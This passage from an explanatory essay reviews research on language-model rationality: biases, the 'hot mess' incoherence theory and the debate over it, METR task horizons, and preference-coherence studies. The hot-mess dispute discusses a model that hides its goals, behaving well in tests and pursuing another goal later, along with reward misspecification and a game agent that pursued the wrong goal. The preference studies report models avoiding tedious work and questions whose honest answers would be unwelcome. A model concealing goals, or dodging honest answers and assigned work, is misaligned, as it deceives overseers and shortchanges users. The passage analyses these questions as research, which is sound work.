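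The size of the effect varied between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, whereas DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%. A large shift can be rational. A voter who wants to save other people should care about how they will vote, and might expect more of them to choose B after reading that everyone could survive. Since the models had to answer with a single letter, we can't tell whether any of them reasoned this way. We would also need to know how people respond to the two wordings before calling the shift a human bias.

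### A shopkeeper who ignores the price

In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper orders stock before knowing how much customers will want. Liu and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-8B. Each unit sells for 12 francs, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300 units.

The best order size depends on the unit cost. At a cost of 3, the last unit is worth ordering if it has at least a 25% chance of selling, so the shopkeeper should order 225. At a cost of 9, that chance has to be at least 75%, so the shopkeeper should order only 75. People adjust in the right direction, but not nearly enough.

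| | Average order at cost 3 | Average order at cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

When the cost tripled, people cut their orders by 43 units, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by only 7, and LLaMA-8B ordered more. At a cost of 9, GPT-4 ordered too much, as people did, but by enough to lose money. Ordering 75 units earns about 114 francs a round on average, ordering 134 as people did earns about 46, and ordering 175 as GPT-4 did loses about 84.

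The models did better with other patterns of demand. When demand was usually modest but occasionally very high, GPT-4o came within four units of the best order at both costs. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as close to optimal overall and argue that GPT-4 did worse because it overthought the problem. But with the simple pattern in the table, GPT-4o did only slightly better than GPT-4 when units were expensive and slightly worse when they were cheap.

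This problem is hard to classify as a test of either beliefs or preferences. The models had instructions to maximise profit, so their preferences can't explain a bad order, and the calculation takes two lines. The large models of 2023 and 2024 could still get a problem with a definite answer wrong.

Models look more rational on broader tests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, combined tests from six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory, and found that larger models were generally more rational. But a general score can hide opposite trends like those Bini and colleagues found. Some of the tests are also questionnaires that ask people to rate themselves, for example on how much they enjoy thinking, and a model could do well on these by describing a thoughtful person.

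Zhou and colleagues also found that models were more rational in realistic situations than in abstract ones. Payne found nearly the reverse, so it is too early to say whether realistic situations make models more or less rational.

### Copying people even when they are wrong

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether a language model will make a certain choice after reading that most people make it. The study used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

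Researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they were worth exactly the same. They also told the models that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with similar examples, or gave the same examples with the names reversed. The models then chose between a fixed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. When the fixed amount was also 10, so that favouring a currency lost nothing, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed the popular preference. When the fixed amount was 5, so that taking it gave up half the value, 17% still did.

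Following people's preference for Tenits when it cost nothing is defensible, since people may have had some reason for it. In a second experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That doesn't show which currency people like, because the two are equivalent and anyone would rather have 12 than 11. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the examples as evidence that people liked Tenits more.

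The other experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Researchers measure it with a number that is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally and 2 for someone who would need a possible gain of $10 to accept an equal chance of losing $5. Qwen scored 1.74 after reading about an experiment in which people avoided losses, and about 0.94 after reading about one in which they sought gains. GPT-4o scored roughly 1.24 and 1.07. The scores were almost the same whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although a sensible reader would trust the larger one much more.

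Finally, the models read summaries of real research. GPT-4o scored 1.09 without a summary, 1.79 after reading one that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that put it at 1.07. The first summary presents loss aversion as a bias, so Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on human errors could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in language models.

That experiment instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, which weakens this conclusion. When the information was a report about loss-averse people, the instruction could reasonably be interpreted as a request to answer as those people would. All the experiments also showed the model the human behaviour directly, so they don't measure how much it copies from its training text.

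Bini and colleagues found that warning models about a bias can make it worse. They gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them, as rational investors, to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions about their theory, the share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than when the models were simply told to act as rational investors. That simpler instruction had raised rational answers by only about 4 points.

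Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that having GPT-4o decide about all the lotteries together was a partial remedy. The reports of human behaviour then affected it only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its average payoff. Seeing the options in a regular series may have helped the truck drivers in a similar way.

### Why the errors occur and whether they will fade

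Imitation is the simplest explanation for these biases, but it is incomplete. A system trained to predict text succeeds when it writes what a person would have written, including the mistakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that language models seem irrational because researchers judge them by standards that differ from the goals of their training. If imitation explained everything, better models should reproduce every kind of human error more faithfully, but their errors about beliefs declined.

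One can repair the explanation by adding that human writing also contains correct answers, which better models are better at finding. Capable models should then keep a human error where most writers treat it as normal, and lose it where enough writers explain the right answer. This would make them more accurate, but would not necessarily make their preferences more like an ideal agent's.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval is partly responsible for the models' human-like preferences. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the sort they prefer. This training should reward correct beliefs, because people can check the answer to a probability problem. But they may have nothing to check a choice between two gambles against, and may simply approve of the choice they would have made themselves.

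This explanation accounts for both trends, but none of these studies tested it directly. All twelve models had some training of this kind, including Claude 2, which gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question. The explanation therefore depends on how much of this training each model had and how well it worked, which companies rarely publish. A better test would ask one model the same questions before and after the training. If the explanation is right, human-like preferences will last as long as developers keep training on human approval, however capable the models become.

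A third possibility is that people and language models make similar errors because both have limited capacity. Liu and colleagues favour something like this because the models kept making ordering errors when given the formula for the best order. They attribute the errors to the models' design, which may give too much weight to whatever comes first or last in a conversation. But a habit learned from human text could also persist after a model is given the formula, so the result is not strong evidence for limits in the design.

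Limited capacity is most convincing as an explanation of bad forecasts, which were worse in small models and at longer range. If it is the cause, these errors should shrink as models get more computation, as in the scarcity argument about people. It explains the results on the 1979 problems less well, because those problems need almost no calculation and three of the four large models still switched every time. The large models were also less rational than the small ones on preference questions in general.

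Limited capacity is probably the main source of language models' errors about beliefs, while their preferences probably come more from training on human text and approval. If so, models should fairly reliably become more accurate as they become more capable, but their preferences will depend on what developers reward. A system rewarded only for its trading profit would have much less reason to copy the human tendency to gamble to avoid losses. It might still learn to give losses extra weight if bankruptcy ended its trading.

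## The claim that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, 2023 to 2026

Some of the errors that Bini and colleagues found in language models, such as switching from the sure 500 to the gamble, were very consistent. But language models also make mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, as tired people do. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents generally behave less coherently the more intelligent they are, which he called the hot mess theory. If it is true, enhanced minds will look less like ideal rational agents than we do.

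Sohl-Dickstein was responding to the fear that a superintelligent machine would pursue a slightly wrong goal with perfect consistency. He saw no such consistency in language models or in humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth and constantly undermine their own plans. When a language model does something unexpected, he wrote, it is usually doing something ill-conceived that depends on chance or on small details of the prompt's wording, and almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

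He also argued that it is hard to make all of a complex system's actions serve one purpose. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so it has few ways to work against itself, whereas a person can turn up the heating and leave the window open.

### Ranking sixty animals, people, institutions and models

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein had four people list machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He told the second group to consider how well one could explain each entry's behaviour as optimising a single utility function, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entry avoided undermining itself.

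The 11 raters all had PhDs or were working towards them, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. He shuffled the starting order and asked each rater about only one of the two qualities, so that nobody would think about how the two were related.

The results fitted Sohl-Dickstein's theory. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, the entries that one group rated more intelligent tended to be those that the other group rated less coherent. Raters also judged models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce.

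The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein was suspicious of what they had been measuring. He called the survey a pilot experiment because the raters were a few people he knew with similar backgrounds. He also worried that people may not understand the plans of cleverer animals. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain less of what it does.

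A critic made a similar point about an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull the lever when it needs water, whereas a rat might learn to. Yet the tree may seem more coherent, because a short description covers nearly everything it does.

The way people choose entries for a list can also alone produce a negative relation between intelligence and coherence. Suppose half of all institutions are intelligent and half are coherent, independently of each other. Someone listing well-known institutions will probably leave out those that are neither, because few people have heard of them. Half of the intelligent institutions on the list will then be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. This objection applies less to the animals, since people can list an animal such as an ant without finding it impressive. Still, the survey is weak evidence about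 what happens to a mind as it becomes more capable.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace these opinions with something researchers could measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, attempted this for language models, and he was one of the team. They gave a model the same question many times and separated the consistent part of its error from the part that varied:

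Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from that average. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that reads 3 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. The average squared error is 9 for both, but subtracting 3 kg from every reading corrects only the first scale.

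Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

A model can improve in every way and still have a higher error-incoherence, as in this invented example:

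| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The large model makes a fifth of the small model's error, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is three times as high only because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

This is easiest to see with a single test that a model either passes or fails. If it passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Over many tests, error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence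 of 0.

Vul and colleagues' sampling model gives a rough idea of how an ideal rational agent would score on error-incoherence. In the model, a driver chooses between a bridge and a tunnel by imagining samples of the traffic. With one sample, she is wrong 42% of the time and her error-incoherence is 0.5. With fifteen, she is wrong 32% of the time and her error-incoherence is about 0.15. With unlimited samples, she is still wrong on 30% of days, but her error-incoherence is 0 because she would make the same choice however often she reconsidered it.

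Greater thinking power should therefore reduce error-incoherence if a mind's information stays the same. But larger language models usually also know more, which removes bias and so raises error-incoherence. A rise in it doesn't by itself mean that a model has become less like an ideal agent.

### What happened when models reasoned for longer

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. These are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks included answering questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software. Calculating bias requires a definite right answer, which most of these tasks have.

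The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set, so the answers varied partly because of random sampling and partly because the examples differed.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all the tasks. To check whether this was simply because models write more about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern in software repair when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

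Making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't necessarily raise a model's error-incoherence, though one commenter thought it trivial that it would. A model could make more mistakes but make the same ones every time, which would lower its error-incoherence. On a single pass-or-fail test, a lower pass rate always lowers it. The finding about length is therefore more informative than it looks.

However, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is roughly what the sampling model predicts. The earlier result therefore doesn't mean that more thinking makes a model erratic. An unusually long answer may instead be a sign of a problem, such as the model going back and forth between two approaches, but the experiment didn't establish why some answers ran long.

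Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. But independent slips would not produce the rise in error-incoherence they found. Suppose a walker drifts 0.1 cm left per step on average, and random wobbles add a variance of 1 per step. After 10 steps, his squared bias is 1 and his variance is 10, so his error-incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps, his squared bias is 10,000 and his variance is only 1,000, so his error-incoherence is 0.09. If slips explain the rise in language models, they probably compound, as when an early guess about a software fault determines which files a model examines for the rest of the attempt.

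Averaging several attempts reduces variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging six answers from the large model in the invented example would reduce its variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.33. This is easy with examination questions but usually impossible when actions have consequences, because an action such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

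### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The evidence on size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how much the largest Qwen3 model wrote in response. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest general knowledge questions.

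On hard questions, bias fell somewhat faster than variance as models got larger. Length was also a better predictor than model size of how incoherent the errors were.

In a more artificial experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface in a series of short steps. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model then had to find the lowest point itself from thousands of starting points. Larger models got closer to it, but increasing size reduced bias much more than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

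The small models' bias probably came from lack of ability. After a while they could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress. Someone who wants to reach the bottom of a valley but gets stuck at the same point halfway down every time still has the right goal.

### The dispute over what the measurement means

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

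In February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the original versions of the paper and the blog post misled readers by calling the measure "incoherence", which suggests a mind working against itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence above 0.99, even though it was almost never wrong. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0.

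The critic also accused the researchers of selective emphasis, since in most of their experiments larger models' errors were at least as coherent as smaller models' errors. The critic had first made a stronger version of this complaint, but softened it after a commenter pointed out that the results for the leading companies' models were mixed.

The most serious objection concerns models with hidden goals. A model that behaved well in tests and later pursued another goal would make only scattered mistakes there, unrelated to that goal. Its error-incoherence would be high, but this would not show that it had no consistent goal.

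One of the researchers replied in the comments, agreed with some of the criticism and promised a revision. The researcher conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. A more exact term, according to the reply, would be "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other, neither of which the team had studied.

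The later version of the paper uses the term error-incoherence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relation between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the results, which they had previously called "evidence" about future failures, "a piece of evidence". The nuclear power plant example remains, as does the paper's prediction that AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That prediction goes further than these experiments can support.

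Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. In one experiment, a video game agent learned to run to the right, although its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Whenever running right didn't lead to the coin, the agent made the same mistake. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not a strong planner with a wrong goal.

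That seems right, but the evidence is weak when it comes from examinations. A model that always misses a chemistry question in the same way probably has a false belief about chemistry, and we can't infer its goals from that. Also, a good agent should vary its behaviour in some tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can't be exploited, while one who always plays rock is easy to beat. If we marked each move against the one that would have won, the random player would have the higher error-incoherence.

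Hägele and colleagues also argued that language models are unlikely to pursue a goal steadily by default, because almost none of the systems that move step by step from one state to the next consistently pursue a fixed objective. The critic replied, using a passage from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of those systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. Developers don't pick systems at random. They put great effort into training models to finish long and difficult jobs, so the rarity of systems that pursue a fixed objective is a poor guide to what that effort will produce.

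The researchers acknowledge a different danger. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training may remove the variance and leave a model that reliably pursues the wrong thing. They think their own tasks had little of this error in what was rewarded, which makes the tasks a poor guide to cases with a lot of it.

### Relative and absolute coherence

In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by “coherence”. One meaning was relative coherence, which is how well a mind coordinates its parts compared with what it could achieve by making small rearrangements, and the other was absolute coherence, which is how much it can coordinate at all.

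The participant's example was Google, which was probably better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. Suppose a firm of ten people could produce 10 units of work with perfect cooperation, and it produces 9. A firm of 100,000 could produce 100,000 but produces only 30,000, because departments duplicate each other's projects and hold pointless meetings. The larger firm has lower relative coherence, 30% against 90%, but it coordinates far more work.

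Individual minds can change in the same way. An infant can do perhaps five things, and it uses most of them to get food and sleep. An adult has many more abilities and leaves far more of the potential of those abilities unused. A student who learns some theorems from a textbook may be able to solve the exercises without seeing how the theorems connect to the rest of mathematics. She has become better at mathematics, but she now has more to gain from connecting what she knows.

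The hot mess theory is more plausible in a form based on how abilities interact, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of abilities. Ten abilities make 45 pairs that might work together or interfere, while a hundred make 4,950. A mind that keeps acquiring abilities may create opportunities for better coordination faster than it can use them. Its coherence could then fall, relative to what it could achieve, for as long as it keeps growing.

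Another participant distinguished this kind of unused potential from real conflict. The student's new theorems do her no harm, but someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment lacks goal coherence and wastes effort. The coherence argument applies most directly to such conflict. The hospital administrator who could save more lives by moving money also falls short in relative coherence, and a capable mind that noticed such a loss would have reason to correct it.

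An enhanced mind might still leave many of its inconsistencies uncorrected. It can spend its effort on correcting them or on pursuing its goals with the abilities it already has, and the second may achieve more. A fast-growing mind might find few of the repairs Omohundro described worth the effort.

Low relative coherence would not make such a mind ineffective. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a mind's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total rises from 10 to 1,000 while the fraction falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness rises from 9 to 300. Critics of the 2023 survey made this point with amoebas, which behave much more simply and consistently than people. People can still kill millions of them by pouring bleach down a drain.

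A very capable mind could be further from the ideal agent than we are, relative to what each could achieve, and still pursue any given project far better than we can. Nobody has a good way to measure this relative coherence, because that requires knowing what a mind could have done with the same parts. The evidence about absolute coherence is much better.

### How long a task a model can complete

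Long tasks require many actions that all serve one result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring models by the length of task they can complete. They timed human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how each model's chance of success fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human expert when the model would succeed at it half the time. Models usually work several times faster than the humans.

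This is relevant to coherence because of how a task is defined. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

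In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with more tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
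| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold from the first of these models to the last. It had doubled roughly every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of ruining a task at each step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If the chance of ruin is 0.1%, it has an even chance of getting through about 693. A model that still makes as many mistakes but corrects nine out of ten of them gains just as much, so a mind can have high absolute coherence without being free of error.

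The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are only approximate.

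In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could complete almost all of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Absolute coherence in this kind of work has therefore grown very quickly, but we can't say how far it has grown in the newest models.

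The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier tasks. METR compares its human timings to those of a new employee or outside contractor, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who compared long and short attempts by the same model. A new model may complete jobs that its predecessor could not and still fail erratically on the longest jobs it can attempt. If that pattern continues, models at every level of capability would fail erratically, but more capable models would do so on harder work.

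METR's data suggest that even these failures may be less erratic than the phrase "hot mess" implies. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its error-incoherence would be only about 0.17, because most of its failures would be on tasks it never completed. METR now runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 might occasionally complete some of the tasks it always failed, and the true figure could be higher. But the consistent failures were most likely due to a lack of ability, not the pursuit of some other goal.

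METR also specifies the goal of each task. A model with a long time horizon can organise hundreds of actions around a goal someone else has set, which is one part of what an ideal agent does. But it might do this equally well for two employers with opposite aims, and it need not have a stable ranking of outcomes of its own. Researchers have to test the consistency of its preferences separately, by having it choose between outcomes.

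## Whether more capable models have more consistent preferences, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can check a language model's preferences for contradictions far more thoroughly than a person's, because a model can answer hundreds of thousands of questions about what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Later tests support that conclusion for some kinds of choice but not for others.

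### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". According to a later version of the paper, they asked about each pair 20 times and swapped the order of the outcomes half the time.

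A model often answers the same question differently on different attempts. The researchers therefore gave each outcome two numbers, an average utility μ and a spread σ. They treated each answer as if the model had drawn a utility for both outcomes from bell curves and picked the higher. The chance that it picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns a distance into a probability, which is 50% at a distance of 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. A computer adjusts the μs and σs until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the real ones.

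Suppose the square root equals 1 for every pair. A model picks a bicycle over a mug 84% of the time, so the bicycle's utility is 1 higher than the mug's. It picks a holiday over the bicycle 69% of the time, so the holiday's utility is another 0.5 higher. The model should then pick the holiday over the mug 93% of the time. If it usually picks the mug instead, no utilities can fit all three results.

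The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. By default, the method fits utilities to about 9,000 of them, chosen to be as informative as possible. The researchers then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's usual choice in pairs they had left out. For GPT-4o the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

They also measured the rate of intransitive cycles, the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. They repeatedly picked three outcomes at random, checked which one the model preferred in each pair, and counted how often the preferences formed a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of preferences are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

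### What grew with capability, and what became more human

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The higher a model's score, the better its fitted utilities tended to predict its choices (correlation 0.76). More capable models also tended to value lotteries more as an ideal rational agent would. The researchers had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes, and worked out each lottery's utility from these choices. The gap between this utility and the average utility of the lottery's prizes tended to shrink as capability rose (correlation −0.87).

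These are large effects, and they concern two of the four axioms fairly directly. The evidence on completeness is weaker. Larger models picked the same outcome more consistently over the 20 attempts, and the researchers took this decisiveness as a sign of growing completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes and tosses a coin also satisfies completeness. And a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to report that it can't rank the two. Thornley's woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo would have to name a city. Adding a small bonus to one option, as with her extra $100 a year, would be a better test.

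Another of the team's results suggests that larger models are less like an ideal agent in how they value delayed payments. The team had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, then calculated how much each model discounted delayed payments. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. This curve fitted larger models better, while the exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage every month, fitted them worse.

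People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which makes them change their minds as payments get closer. Suppose someone divides any sum due in n months by 1 + 0.1n. Offered $1,000 today or $1,150 in two months, she values the later payment at $958 and takes the $1,000. If both payments are a year further off, she values them at $455 and $479, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, she will take the $1,000 instead. Her preferences contain no cycle on either date. A more capable model could therefore rank options more consistently at any one time and still become more human in how it handles delays. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that three of their four large models became impatient as a reward got close.

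### Choices the model has to carry out

When a model says it would like a parrot but doesn't receive one, its answer is only a stated preference, and people's stated preferences often differ from their revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models from ten companies carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and had to answer it. In another, it picked one of two occupational tasks and had to start work. To save money, the researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens (words or fragments of words), but the model did not know this when it chose.

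Wang and colleagues used 200 questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Most came from Quora. They divided the questions into 20 groups, each with one question from every category, and had the models compare every pair within a group. Each group of ten questions contains 120 sets of three, so each model had 2,400 chances to produce a cycle.

More capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Six other measures of how advanced a model is, including its release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82, so the trend does not depend on the choice of index. More capable models also had stronger preferences. The result is useful because the questions and tasks were much closer to models' ordinary work than a list of world events is.

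However, part of the trend may come from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it comes first or because it comes second. This bias is strong in some models. On the occupational tasks, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first option were 257 to 1 when the tasks were otherwise equally attractive.

Position bias affected the two studies differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always said "A" would look indifferent between all the options. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the choices without pooling them. In that study, the same model would appear to choose at random and would produce cycles about a quarter of the time, even though it had no preferences that could conflict.

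Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation on questions fell to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation was −0.43, which is too weak to be statistically reliable with so few models. On the occupational tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which is no clear trend. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.70 to 0.35.

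Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models. They argue that circular choices are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or conflicting values. This is right if the concern is exploitation, since a trader who knew of the bias could always list his own offer first. It is less convincing if the question is whether models develop more coherent values as they become more capable. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases than those that did not, so some of the apparent growth in coherence may just be more careful reading.

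The study also found that models shared many preferences. Nearly all of them preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because developers are unlikely to train a model to avoid tedious work. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from.

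According to Wang and colleagues, Yamin and colleagues (2026) also compared models' revealed preferences with their stated ones and found only moderate internal coherence. This is compatible with coherence rising with capability, because even the best models may have reached only moderate coherence.

### Improving one option step by step

If you prefer a good generator to a week's holiday, you should also prefer an excellent generator to the holiday. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on this principle. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single feature. Each outcome and its variations formed a ladder of seven steps, with the original in the middle. People revised some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a real improvement.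 The researchers discarded ladders that failed the checks and kept 100.

They then compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements about other subjects, 20 times each. As the steps improve, a model should choose the ladder's outcome over a given statement at least as often as before. The 100 ladders and 30 statements gave 3,000 sequences per model, each with seven percentages, one for each step. A model's score is the share of its sequences that never decrease.

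| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that Mini's score may be due to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, but they did not test this.

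Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made more difference than size, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Results from the other families support this much less. Reasoning raised scores by only two to four percentage points for Nemotron and Opus, and it lowered GLM's score by almost nine.

When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so the dips can't be due to models not knowing which step was better.

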